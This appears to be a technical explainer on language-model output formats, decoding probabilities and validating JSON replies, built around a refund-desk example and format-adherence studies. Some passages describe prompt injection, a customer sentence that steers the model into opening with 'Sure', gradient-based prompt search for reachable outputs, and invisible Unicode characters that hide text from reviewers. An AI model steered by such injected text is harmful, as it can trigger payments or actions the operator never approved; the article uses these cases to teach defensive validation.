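# Output formats for language models: why a model can emit anything, and how a program should accept its replies

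## How a program uses a language model's reply

A large language model is software that continues text. When a person reads the continuation, its exact form hardly matters, because a greeting at the top or an answer in the second paragraph does no harm. But many replies now go to programs, which use them to do things such as file a ticket, choose the next step of a job or pay a customer. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "LLM call site" for the place in the code where a program builds a request, calls a model and acts on the reply. There, the program uses a model to work out what the user wants or judge whether an action is allowed, where an older program would have run a parser or a policy check.

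The program must be able to read the reply, so the developer adds an instruction about its format, such as "only return JSON". This instruction is a request within the text that the model continues, and the model can still produce any output.

At an online shop's refund desk, for example, a model reads a customer's message together with the shop's instructions. A program then reads the model's reply and either issues a refund or does not.

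### Tokens, context and the generation loop

*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) describes a tokenizer as cutting raw text into tokens, the units that a model reads and writes. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about four characters. Capitals and spaces matter, so "approve", "Approve" and "approve" with a space in front may be different tokens even though a reader sees the same word.

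The vocabulary is the complete list of tokens a model can write. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports that the list for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has 248,320 entries. Of these, 256 are single bytes, and merging them produces every longer piece of text in the list. The list contains the braces, quotation marks and digits of a JSON object as well as the words of an apology, so the model can write either.

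A model's context is all the text it has received and generated so far. At the refund desk, the context holds the shop's instructions, the customer's message and any part of the reply already generated, in that order. In *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) write the input as x and the tokens of the reply as y₁, y₂ and so on. At step t, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability that depends on x and on the reply tokens before step t. A decoding procedure then picks one token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Software appends the chosen token to the context and repeats the process.

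The generation loop only appends text, so the model cannot delete anything it has already written. If a reply opens with "Sure, here is the JSON:", that opening stays even if a flawless object follows.

The generation loop usually ends when the model produces an end token or the reply reaches a length limit. An end token is a special vocabulary entry that marks the reply as complete. The message format that OpenAI documents for developers includes one, and software should stop generating when it appears. The model chooses the end token the same way it chooses any other token, so it can come too early or too late. The caller sets the length limit as a maximum number of tokens. When the count reaches it, the software stops, even in the middle of a word, and the reply is truncated. Truncation is more likely than it looks with models that reason before answering, because OpenAI counts the hidden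 reasoning tokens as output too. A limit of several hundred tokens can cut off a sixty-token object if the reasoning uses most of the limit first.

Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes a field in every successful response that a program can check to see whether the reply ended naturally, reached a token limit, filled the context window or was a refusal, in which the model declines the task. A refusal flagged by the company's safety classifiers arrives with the ordinary HTTP status code for success, and a truncated reply also counts as a successful response, so a program that checks only for errors will treat either one as an answer.

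### JSON, schemas, parsing and validating

JSON is a text format for structured data. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) allows four simple kinds of value (strings, numbers, true or false, and null) and two that contain other values, arrays and objects. An object is a list of name-value pairs in curly brackets, separated by commas. Each name is in quotation marks and followed by a colon. The grammar is strict, so "True" with a capital is an error, and so is a number with a leading zero. Only whitespace may appear before or after the outermost value.

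A text can obey all of this and still be useless to the program that receives it. `{"colour": "red"}` is good JSON and no answer to a refund request. What the refund desk needs is a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and allowed values a reply must have. The usual language for writing one is JSON Schema, itself a form of JSON, and the desk's schema fits in five lines:

```json
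{"type": "object", "additionalProperties": false,
 "required": ["decision", "amount_cents", "reason"],
 "properties": {"decision": {"enum": ["approve", "deny", "review"]},
   "amount_cents": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 5000},
   "reason": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 200}}}
```

*JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2020) defines most of these keywords. `enum` lists the permitted values, and the reply must match one of them exactly. `minimum` and `maximum` are inclusive, so a maximum of 5000 allows 5000 itself. An `integer` is any number with a zero fractional part, so 1250.0 passes as well as 1250. `maxLength` limits the number of characters, not tokens. `properties` constrains only the fields that are present, so without `required`, an empty object (`{}`) would satisfy the whole schema. Setting `additionalProperties` to false rejects any field that the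 schema does not list.

JSON Schema is widely used but is not yet a finished internet standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes such standards, approved a JSON Schema working group in April 2026 and gave the group until May 2027 to request publication, according to the group's history in the IETF's *JSON Schema (jsonschema)* (2026). In its draft, the group warns implementors not to replace the widely used versions with the draft yet.

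The draft *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026) distinguishes a JSON text from a JSON value. The text is a string of bytes, which is all that a model can send. The value is the structured data that a program holds in memory. A parser converts the text into a value or rejects it. A validator then tests the value against the schema.

Consider this reply:

```json
{"decision": "aprove", "amount_cents": "1250", "reason": ""}
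```

The reply parses, but the validator rejects it because "aprove" is not a permitted decision and the quotation marks around 1250 make that value a string instead of a number. The empty reason passes because the schema sets a maximum length but no minimum.

A JSON Schema validator also has little information to work with. Under the rules that Dusseault and colleagues set out, a keyword may accept or reject an input based only on the schema and the input itself, so the validator cannot look up whether the customer ever bought anything.

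### The refund desk

The shop's prompt tells the model to return only a JSON object with three fields: "decision", which must be approve, deny or review; "amount_cents", a whole number from 0 to 5000; and "reason", at most 200 characters long. When the decision is "approve", the program pays the customer the stated amount, which can be no more than $50. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for the $12.50 that a new lid costs. A reply that keeps the format looks like this:

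```json
{"decision": "approve", "amount_cents": 1250, "reason": "Lid arrived cracked; customer asks for the cost of a new one."}
```

The model might instead wrap the same object in a markdown fence, the rows of backticks that tell a chat application to display something as code:

````
```json
{"decision": "approve", "amount_cents": 1250, "reason": "Lid arrived cracked."}
```
````

A person would call this the right answer. A strict parser stops at the first backtick, because no JSON value begins with one.

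Or the model might answer the customer in prose:

```
I'm sorry, but I can't approve this refund without a photo of the damage.
```

Or the reply might hit the length limit:

```
{"decision": "approve", "amount_cents": 1250, "reason": "Lid arrived cra
```

A strict parser rejects the fenced object, the apology and the fragment, so the validator never runs on them. A programmer may still be tempted to use the two fields in the fragment that decide the payment, because both arrived complete.

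If the programmer had skipped the parser and searched the raw text for the word "approve", the program would have paid in all three cases, including the one in which the model turned the customer down. Weng and colleagues found a similar mistake in STORM, an open-source research agent. STORM prompts a model to judge whether a user's topic is appropriate and to reply with exactly "Yes." or with "No" and a reason. The code tests only whether the reply starts with "No", so a lowercase "no" or a refusal lets the topic through.

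### Why a return type gives no protection here

Programmers are used to stronger guarantees from ordinary functions than a model gives. If the refund desk were an ordinary function, its author could declare that it returns a record with a decision, an amount and a reason. In many languages the compiler, which translates the source code before it runs, would reject a version that returned an apology instead. In others, the runtime system can check the type as the program runs and raise an error. Weng and colleagues make the broader point that code fixes what a conventional function does, so callers can rely on its specification without checking it again. A model's behaviour varies from run to run, its input can steer it, and its reply reaches the program as a string whatever the prompt asks for.

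*Play by the Type Rules* (2025) illustrates the problem with a database query that compares a stored age with a number supplied by a model. With no hint about the type, the model may return "The answer is 40." The database, SQLite, can automatically convert the string "40" to a number, but not a sentence. The query may still run without a visible error, because SQLite ranks any text above any number. If the ages are stored as numbers, the sentence counts as greater than all of them. Adding "Return type: int" to the prompt can get a sufficiently capable model to return only "40", but that reply is still a string, and the model may not always follow the hint.

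A developer can get the compiler's guarantee back by having the model write code instead of data. In *LACUNA* (2026), a program requests information about Alan Turing and declares that the result must be a Person, with a name, a birth year and a field of work. The model writes an expression that constructs a Person. The expression must match the declared type, so the result cannot have a missing field or a field of the wrong type. The birth year could still be wrong, because the type accepts any whole number.

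### The output contract and the strength of its rules

That birth year is one example of a general gap between the form of a reply and what the program needs from it. The output contract is everything the receiving program relies on a reply to satisfy, in form and in meaning. At the refund desk, the schema covers the form. The rest of the contract is about the world: the customer must have bought the kettle, paid at least the amount claimed, and not already been refunded. An approval of $50 for a $12.50 lid satisfies the schema but breaks the contract. Weng and colleagues argue that, for a model call, no part of such a contract that concerns the reply holds by construction, so each part holds only where the program checks it.

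Prompt injection is text that someone puts in the material a model reads to make the model do what they want. It can work because a model does not inherently distinguish instructions from data and only predicts the next token from the text so far (David C, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2025).

A rule's value therefore depends on who or what can break it. Weng and colleagues, who studied 496 call sites in open-source software, sort rules into three strengths. The refund desk's $50 limit could have any of the three.

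A prompt-only refund limit is the sentence "Never refund more than $50" in the shop's instructions to the model. No code checks the model's reply, so the limit fails whenever the model makes a mistake or a customer's message leads it to approve a larger refund.

The limit becomes code-checked when the program compares "amount_cents" with 5000 before it pays and rejects anything larger. A persuasive customer can still get the model to write 900000, but the payment does not go through unless the check itself has a bug. (Constrained decoding, in which software removes the tokens that would break a schema while the model is still writing, moves part of this work to an earlier moment.)

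A capability-bound rule needs no check on the reply, because the component cannot break the rule. For example, the shop could have its payment provider give the refund program an account that cannot send more than $50 in one transfer. The program then could not exceed that limit even if its own check were faulty. Similarly, if the shop never connects the model to the payment system, the model can recommend a refund but cannot send one.

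Each of these strengths describes a single rule, and one reply can depend on rules of every strength. At the refund desk, the limit on each transfer might be capability-bound and the list of decisions code-checked, while the requirement that the reason be true appears only in the prompt. A limit on each transfer also doesn't cap the total, so an account that cannot send more than $50 at a time can still send $50 a hundred times.

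## Why a model can emit any string its vocabulary can spell

An instruction such as "only return JSON" cannot rule out an apology. To do so, it would have to reduce the probability of some token in the apology to exactly zero, and the formula that produces the probabilities never returns zero. Decoding settings can set probabilities to zero, but each zero applies only to one step in one context, and whoever writes the input helps determine that context.

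### From scores to probabilities

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, describe the last stage of the calculation. The model condenses the context into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Multiplying the hidden state by a fixed matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, gives every token a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, a setting the caller chooses, the probability of token i is

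pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential of a finite number is always greater than zero, even when the number is very negative: exp(−50) is about 2 × 10⁻²². So every token with a finite score has a probability above zero. The instruction about JSON is part of the context and changes the scores. It may push the score of "Sure" a long way down, but only to another finite number.

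In a simplified example, the first token of a reply at the refund desk can be one of only four: an opening brace (with a score of 9), a code fence (6), "Sure" (4) or "I" (2). At a temperature of 1, softmax gives the brace a probability of 94.6%, the fence 4.7%, "Sure" 0.64% and "I" 0.09%. The brace, which starts the right format, is by far the most likely, but about one reply in eighteen still starts with something else.

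The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. None of these factors is zero, so the product isn't either. With plain sampling, the support (the set of outputs with a probability above zero) therefore contains every sequence of tokens within the length limit, including the correct refund decision, the apology, and a page of closing braces.

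More training does not eliminate the tail of unlikely tokens. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) explain why this tail exists in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*. The training penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so training favours a model that leaves a little probability on every token. Training on millions of JSON replies can make the tail thinner. But Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) argue in *Controllable AI* that training alone cannot certify behaviour that depends on the context at run time, because no training procedure can list all the contexts in advance.

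Software outside the model can make a token's probability exactly zero, which an instruction cannot do. Constrained decoding does this by replacing the token's score with minus infinity, whose exponential is zero.

### What temperature, top-k and top-p change

Software divides every score by the temperature. In the example, the fence's probability falls from 4.7% to about 0.25% at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to about 17% at 2. It stays above zero at any positive temperature. A temperature of exactly zero would mean dividing by zero, so software treats that setting as greedy decoding.

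Truncation does set some tokens' probabilities to zero. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and discards the rest. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens, taking only as many as it needs for their probabilities to add up to at least p. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one. Finlayson and colleagues treat greedy decoding as the extreme case, in which only one token remains.

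With top-p set to 0.95, the brace's 94.6% is just short of the threshold, so the procedure adds the fence, reaches 99.3% and stops. "Sure" and "I" now have a probability of zero, but the fence will still open about 47 of every 1,000 replies. If the brace had started with 95%, top-p would have removed the fence too. Hewitt and colleagues report a real case in which GPT-2 large puts 96% on "Trump" after the word "Donald", so top-p at 0.95 removes every other continuation.

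Now suppose that a customer adds a sentence to the complaint, asking for an answer that begins with "Sure", and that this sentence raises the score of "Sure" by 6. The size of the change is invented, but the arithmetic is not:

| First token | Score | Probability | After top-p 0.95 | Score with added sentence | Probability | After top-p 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening brace | 9 | 94.6% | 95.3% | 9 | 26.5% | 26.9% |
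| Code fence | 6 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 6 | 1.3% | 0 |
| "Sure" | 4 | 0.64% | 0 | 10 | 72.1% | 73.1% |
| "I" | 2 | 0.09% | 0 | 2 | 0.02% | 0 |

Truncation had reduced the probability of "Sure" to exactly zero, but "Sure" became the most likely token when the customer added one sentence. Truncation works from the probabilities at each step, so it removes different tokens when the context changes. Greedy decoding doesn't prevent this, because it always picks the most likely token, which was the brace before the customer added the sentence and "Sure" afterwards. Setting the temperature to zero therefore makes both correct replies and failures more repeatable.

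Truncation also ranks tokens by probability without checking the format, so it can keep an invalid token and discard the one a correct reply needs. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) ran human-written stories, encyclopedia articles and news reports through five open models and checked whether truncation would have kept each token in the text. Top-p at 0.95 kept 211 tokens per step on average, and still excluded 4.7% of the tokens in the human text. Top-k with k = 10 excluded about 18%. These figures probably overstate the loss inside a JSON object, because open-ended prose has many reasonable continuations, but a free-text field like "reason" is closer to prose.

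Garcés Arias and colleagues treat reachability as a property of the model and the decoding rule together, since changing either changes which tokens can appear. They also warn that a library's default settings can exclude more tokens than the setting a developer chose. Two programs that call the same model with the same prompt may therefore be able to produce different sets of strings.

### The reachable set

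At temperature zero, the support in any one context is a single reply. When judging a connection between a model and a program, it is more useful to know which replies *some* input could produce. This is called the reachable set, a term from control theory, the study of how inputs steer a system such as an aircraft or a power grid.

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to prompts. Some of the text is fixed, and the person steering the model can add other tokens. An output is reachable from the fixed text if some choice of added tokens makes the model produce it under greedy decoding. At the refund desk, the shop's instructions are the fixed text and the customer's message is the addition.

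"What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b on Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens. Each test paired a passage with a target token and searched for a short string that would make the target the model's top choice when placed before the passage. For strings of up to three tokens, the search built the string backwards, one token at a time. For strings of four to ten tokens, it used greedy coordinate gradient, which uses the model's gradients to decide which tokens to swap.

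Across 5,000 Wikipedia passages, the token that actually came next was reachable with at most ten added tokens more than 97% of the time. That is the easy case, because the model often ranks the true next token highly anyway. The 75 tokens that the model ranked likeliest after each of 25 passages were reachable at least 85% of the time. The hardest test drew targets evenly from the whole ranking, from likeliest to least likely, and on Falcon-7b ten added tokens reached only 46.43% of them. Among the targets reached, original rank had little to do with how many added tokens were needed, and some of the least likely tokens became the likeliest with four or fewer.

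The 46% may be an underestimate, because a failed search shows only that these two methods found no suitable string of ten tokens or fewer, not that the token is out of reach. Bhargava and colleagues also proved a bound for self-attention, the part of the model that passes information between tokens. The bound rules out a smaller set of outputs as the added text gets longer, and customers can write far more than ten tokens. However, the experiments tested only single-token targets on models that are small and old by current standards, and the search needed access to the models' internals. Still, one wrong token at the start of a JSON reply is enough to make a strict parser reject it.

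Researchers still use these definitions. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the definition of the reachable set and the measure that goes with it, the share of targets that no prompt of up to k tokens can reach.

A stronger claim would be that *every* output has an input that produces it. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves something close to this for the transformer, the design behind most language models. A model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it. The proof, however, lets an attacker choose those numbers freely, while a real prompt can only use the lists that belong to actual tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab also tested GPT-2 on 20 sentences from newspaper articles published long after its training and 25 strings of random words. For all 45, they found input numbers that made the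 model's final layer give exactly the target text.

Jiang and Haghtalab show that the equivalent statement is false for ordinary generation, in which the model's own output becomes part of its input. So their result does not mean that for every possible reply there is a message a customer could type to produce it. It does make it hard to believe that training has put some outputs outside the network's range. Jiang and Haghtalab also point out that full support, which means giving every reply some probability, is a different property, because a model can have it and still have replies that greedy decoding never selects.

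Models can still be hard to steer on purpose. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) asked three small models for stories at a chosen level of formality and told them after each attempt whether the story was too formal or too informal. The researchers had checked that the requested levels were reachable with some input, but without examples in the request, none of the models reached every level within five turns from at least 90% of the conversation openings. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The models did better on simpler, more format-like tasks, and Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing odd or even numbers and strings of a requested length.

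The distinction that Cheng and colleagues draw matters for output formats because a developer needs the format to hold for every message a customer might send, while an attacker needs only one message that breaks it. A model can be unreliable for the developer and convenient for the attacker at the same time, and a high success rate on ordinary messages is little evidence that the format will withstand an attack.

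### Where "anything" stops

Taken literally, "a model can emit anything" is too strong, and there are several exceptions.

The most obvious limit on what a model can emit is length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a maximum of 1,000 steps, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, full-length sequences. That number is finite, but no test suite can cover more than a negligible fraction of them.

Greedy decoding also limits a model to one reply per prompt, so the model cannot produce more different replies than there are prompts it can tell apart. Prompts of ten tokens, for example, cannot cover all the possible replies of twenty. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound from this that also accounts for the finite precision of computer arithmetic. For a given prompt length, some replies become unreachable once the reply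 length passes a threshold proportional to the prompt length. Each further token multiplies the number of possible replies by the size of the vocabulary, while the number of distinguishable prompts stays the same, so the reachable share shrinks exponentially.

They tested the prediction on models from four families by searching for one to five input vectors that would make a frozen model reproduce a target passage exactly. The success rate stayed high up to a certain passage length and then dropped sharply. For Qwen-2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, the model they report in most detail, that length grew almost linearly with the number of vectors, and it was longer for passages from books than for random strings.

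A sequence that is unreachable in this sense can still appear when the software samples. Meyer and colleagues show that its probability cannot exceed 50%. If it did, each token would have more than half the probability at its own step, so greedy decoding would have chosen the sequence. In their introduction, they also claim that no decoding strategy can produce such a sequence, but this doesn't follow from the 50% limit, and plain softmax sampling is a counterexample. The limit concerns long, exact strings, so it doesn't protect a refund program from a reply that contains a code fence.

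A particular 1,000-token reply may be possible under sampling but so improbable that nobody will ever see it. *BOReFT* (2026), a paper on steering language models, therefore counts a sequence as reachable only if the model produces it with at least some chosen probability. That definition is sensible for someone who wants a particular output, but someone who wants to exclude one needs a very low threshold.

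Computers also round very small probabilities to zero. In ordinary single-precision arithmetic, the smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so a token whose score is more than about 104 below the top score gets a probability of exactly zero. In 16-bit half precision, a gap of about 17 is enough. The gap between the brace and "I" in the refund example is 7, so rounding removes neither. Rounding does remove some very unlikely tokens, but scores change with the context, so a token removed in one context can be possible in another.

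Some tokens may never be able to rank first. A model has far more tokens than numbers in its hidden state, so the scores cannot vary independently, and a token can end up in a position where some other token always beats it. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*

*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) searched many public language and translation models for tokens that can never receive the highest score. Only 13 of the translation models had any, and those tokens were rare and noisy. They did not include braces, backticks or common English words. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) still considers it reasonable to assume that a language model can predict every token.

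The program may not see everything the model generates, because server software often strips special tokens, such as the end token, before passing the reply on.

### What a byte-level vocabulary can spell

The vocabularies of many current models can spell any string. Computers store text as bytes, each with one of 256 values. A vocabulary that includes all 256 as tokens, as Qwen's does, can spell any text one byte at a time, even if none of its longer tokens fit.

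One string usually has many spellings as tokens. A model can write a code fence as one token of three backticks or as three tokens of one backtick each, so a developer who blocks only the longer token has not blocked the fence.

Byte tokens can also spell things that are not text. UTF-8, the usual encoding, represents each character with one to four bytes, and only certain combinations are valid. The letter "é" takes two bytes, and the first is invalid on its own. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a vocabulary contains tokens that are invalid UTF-8 on their own, the model can always produce an invalid sequence, which can crash a program that assumes its input is valid. The paper also shows that a program that converts tokens to text one by one, as it might to display a reply while it is still arriving, can get a different result from one that converts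 the whole reply at once, because the two bytes of a character like "é" may arrive in separate tokens.

Training makes invalid bytes less common. Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, trained a small, 355-million-parameter model on English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Its general ability to predict text levelled off after 2.1 billion tokens, but its ability to produce valid UTF-8 took 4.2 billion. Common characters came out valid more often than rare ones. A complaint from a customer whose name contains rare characters is therefore a better test of a refund desk than another complaint written in common ones.

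Valid text can also include control characters, which occupy the first 32 byte values. They include backspace and escape, which give instructions to a terminal, and null, which marks the end of a string in some programs. Unicode, the standard list of characters that UTF-8 encodes, also has invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, which takes three bytes. Its "tag" characters correspond to the ordinary keyboard characters but are not displayed, so a reply can contain a sentence that a human reviewer will not see.

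JSON's grammar forbids raw control characters inside a string but allows escaped ones, so a model can write a null character as the six ordinary characters `\u0000`. It can put those in the "reason" field without using any unusual token, and the reply will satisfy the refund desk's schema.

### Small probabilities over many replies

Such outputs can matter even if they are very rare at any single token, because a reply has many tokens and a service sends many replies.

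Suppose each token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking the format. A 500-token reply then stays intact with probability 0.99999⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.5%, so about 0.5% of replies break. A service that handles 10,000 such replies a day would have about 50 failures. The refund desk's replies are shorter, at around 60 tokens, so about 6 in 10,000 would break.

This calculation assumes, unrealistically, that every token carries the same risk. Almost any word is harmless inside the "reason" string, but the first token determines whether the reply is JSON. In the worked example, that token had a 5.4% chance of being something other than a brace. The formula shows how small risks accumulate, but finding the actual failure rate requires measuring a real model on real messages.

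The objection is weakest when someone is trying to cause the failure. A rate measured on ordinary customers describes the contexts they create, and an attacker can create others. Even an unskilled attacker can keep trying. If "Sure" has a 0.64% chance of opening each reply and the desk samples without truncation, 500 messages give about a 96% chance of seeing it at least once. An attacker who finds the sentence that raises the chance to 72% will usually need only one or two messages.

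## Asking for a format in the prompt, and how often it is kept

Asking for a format usually works because developers train chat models on many requests paired with replies that follow them. The instruction "return only JSON" therefore makes the model more likely to start its reply with an opening brace. But the model has also learned from conversations in which a person reads the answer and an introductory line or a code fence helps, so it may still add one despite the instruction.

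Models sometimes break a format even after being trained on it. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) fine-tuned open models (trained them further on examples of one task) to return the medical terms in a clinical text as a JSON array. When the models had enough room to finish, 11,590 of 11,691 replies contained a complete array. Software had to repair another 92 that broke off early, and nine were unreadable.

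### Nine models with the schema in the prompt

Most developers paste the schema into the prompt and check what comes back, rather than fine-tuning a model for their format. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) measured how often this works for nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026. In three steps, each model listed the people, places and other entities in a question, gathered facts about them, and wrote an answer with a confidence score. The questions came from HotpotQA, a general-knowledge set, and FinanceBench, which covers company finances.

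At every step, the prompt included the full schema and an instruction to return only the JSON, with no code fences, prose or explanation. Nothing restricted which tokens the model could generate. Pydantic, a Python library that validates data, then checked the reply. If the reply failed, the program sent the error message back to the model and requested another reply, up to three more times.

Counting every reply as one attempt, Verma recorded 1,126 failures in 3,997 attempts, a rate of 28.2%. Most of the failures, 878, came from Claude Haiku 4.5, and without that model the rate is 9.3%. The table leaves out 633 attempts that used altered versions of the schema.

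| Model | Attempts | Failures | Failure rate | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,329 | 878 | 66.1% | Code fence |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 313 | 67 | 21.4% | Code fence |
| GPT-4o | 250 | 40 | 16.0% | Schema returned in place of data |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 178 | 28 | 15.7% | Text too long |
| GPT-4o mini | 242 | 33 | 13.6% | Identifier in the wrong pattern |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 266 | 14 | 5.3% | Identifier in the wrong pattern |
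| Claude Opus 4.8 | 265 | 13 | 4.9% | Text too long |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 266 | 11 | 4.1% | Identifier in the wrong pattern |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 255 | 9 | 3.5% | Identifier in the wrong pattern |

GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini failed at nearly the same rate but for three different reasons, so a fix that helps one may do nothing for the others. Newer models did not always follow the format more reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never used a code fence in 502 attempts, but fences account for 41 of the 67 failures of its successor, Sonnet 5. However, none of the GPT-5.6 models returned a copy of the schema, which accounted for 29 of GPT-4o's 40 failures.

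Verma put each failure in one category. The last column translates the categories into the refund desk's terms:

| Failure | Count | Share | What it would look like at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown fence | 681 | 60.5% | The object sits between two rows of backticks |
| Length limit broken | 263 | 23.4% | A "reason" of 230 characters |
| Pattern broken | 126 | 11.2% | An order number in the wrong form, if the schema asked for one |
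| Schema returned | 38 | 3.4% | `{"type": "object", "properties": ...}` |
| Prose before the object | 9 | 0.8% | "Sure, here is the JSON:" and then the object |
| Value not on the list | 8 | 0.7% | A "decision" of "refund" |
| Unreadable | 1 | 0.1% | An empty reply |

The one unreadable reply came from Sonnet 5, which returned nothing after using all 4,096 of its allowed output tokens. Hidden reasoning probably used them up.

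Most of the length failures were near misses. For example, Sonnet 4.6 wrote 251 to 315 characters in a field with a limit of 250. A model writes tokens and has no character counter, so an honest reply at the refund desk would probably break the 200-character limit on "reason" before any other rule. When Verma rechecked Sonnet 4.6's 178 stored replies with higher limits, the failures fell from 28 to 10, so any failure rate depends partly on the schema.

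Answers that failed the schema's pattern check could also be reasonable. When asked for an identifier for a street address, a GPT-5.6 model returned `888_7th_avenue`, but the schema required identifiers to begin with a letter. `building_888_7th_avenue` would have passed, but the task included no instruction to use that version.

### What the fences hid

A fenced reply often breaks another rule too, even when the object inside looks fine. Verma removed the fence from all 681 fenced replies and validated what remained. Only 48.0% passed. The other 354 broke a second rule, and in 327 of them the text was too long.

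The two models that used fences differed a great deal here. Removing the fence rescued 37 of Sonnet 5's 41 fenced replies but only 290 of Haiku 4.5's 640. A developer who tests fence removal on Sonnet 5 would conclude that it solves the problem, and would be wrong about Haiku. (Whether a program should remove fences at all is a separate decision about the parser.)

When a reply is wrapped in a code fence, the parser's error message reports only invalid JSON, not the length of a field inside it. If the program sends that message back to the model, the model gets no information about field length.

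### What retries repaired

All 475 of Haiku 4.5's first attempts came back in a code fence, although the prompt forbade fences. After one error message, 240 of the 475 second attempts passed, while 165 still had a fence. No third or fourth attempt had a fence, and all failures from the third attempt on were about length.

In the end, 451 of the 475 produced a valid reply. The other 24 used all four attempts, and each ended with a field over its limit. The same field had already been too long in the first reply, inside the fence. In 23 of the 24 cases, the program used two of its three retries to report invalid JSON, which left only one attempt after the first message about length. Verma suggests removing the fence before composing the error message, so that the first message reports the excess length, but did not test this.

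Across all nine models, retries fixed 679 of the 704 failed first attempts, and 948 of 973 jobs finished. Haiku needed the most attempts per completed job, 9.36, when three would have been enough.

Even a correct error message does not always help. One rule, a pattern for the identifiers that support the final answer, appeared only in the error messages and not in the prompt. In the only job it failed to complete, GPT-4o mini broke this rule on three attempts in a row and ran out of retries, even though each error message included the pattern.

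Because every retry included the error message, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the message from the effect of trying again. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge where cultural norms apply, resent the original prompt unchanged to three models whose replies its software could not read. None of the new replies was readable. The cases were few and the task was different, but the result favours telling the model what went wrong over repeating the prompt.

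### Stronger wording and examples

Verma also tried two other prompts on Haiku 4.5. The first opened with "CRITICAL" and contained a ban on fences in capital letters and a warning that "any response starting with backticks or prose will be rejected". With this prompt, 33.9% of attempts still had a fence, compared with 49.0% under the ordinary prompt. The second included one correct reply and one incorrect, fenced reply as examples, and 25.0% of attempts had a fence.

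The overall failure rate fell less, from 64.9% to 52.4% with the warning and 50.0% with the examples, because many replies that no longer had a fence now failed for length instead. The ordinary prompt had produced overlong text about as often. Counting replies that also had a fence, 37.8% of attempts broke a length limit with the ordinary prompt and 36.9% with the examples. The comparison between prompts is loose, because the two variants ran on fewer questions and after the ordinary prompt had finished. Verma does not recommend one prompt over another.

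How a prompt shows the format can matter more than how forcefully it demands it. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) examined a cybersecurity test whose prompt showed the answer format as "ANSWER: X". Four of ten models misread the placeholder. Gemma-4 copied it, two others returned mostly empty replies, and one kept writing the instructions. All four gave valid replies once the placeholder was removed. A refund prompt that shows `"decision": "X"` could cause the same mistake.

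A completed example avoids the placeholder but can influence the answer itself. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information*, Hartnett, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that worked examples made small local models worse at choosing diagnostic codes, often because the models stuck too closely to the examples. The study used only five doctors' notes, so the evidence is weak, but it is a reason to check whether adding the kettle reply to the refund prompt makes the desk copy its $12.50 into other refunds.

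### Other models and other formats

Verma's rates should not be applied to another program. Verma alone wrote the schemas, the software that sorted the failures, and the labels used to check that software. In a blind check, the labels agreed with the software on 69 of 100 failures, though most disagreements arose because a text's length is hard to judge by eye. The questions were simply the first in each set. Some models ran at temperature zero and others at their default settings, and both companies have since released newer models.

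Other tests have found much better adherence. Berriche and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to grade the answers of ten models and told it to output only a JSON object with three fields. Its replies were valid JSON for 100.0% of 414,520 multiple-choice answers, to the precision they report, and for 99.99% of 72,100 open-ended answers, which leaves about seven bad replies. If the API's own JSON setting was on, it accounts for some of this success. The object was also far simpler than Verma's, with no length limits or patterns to follow.

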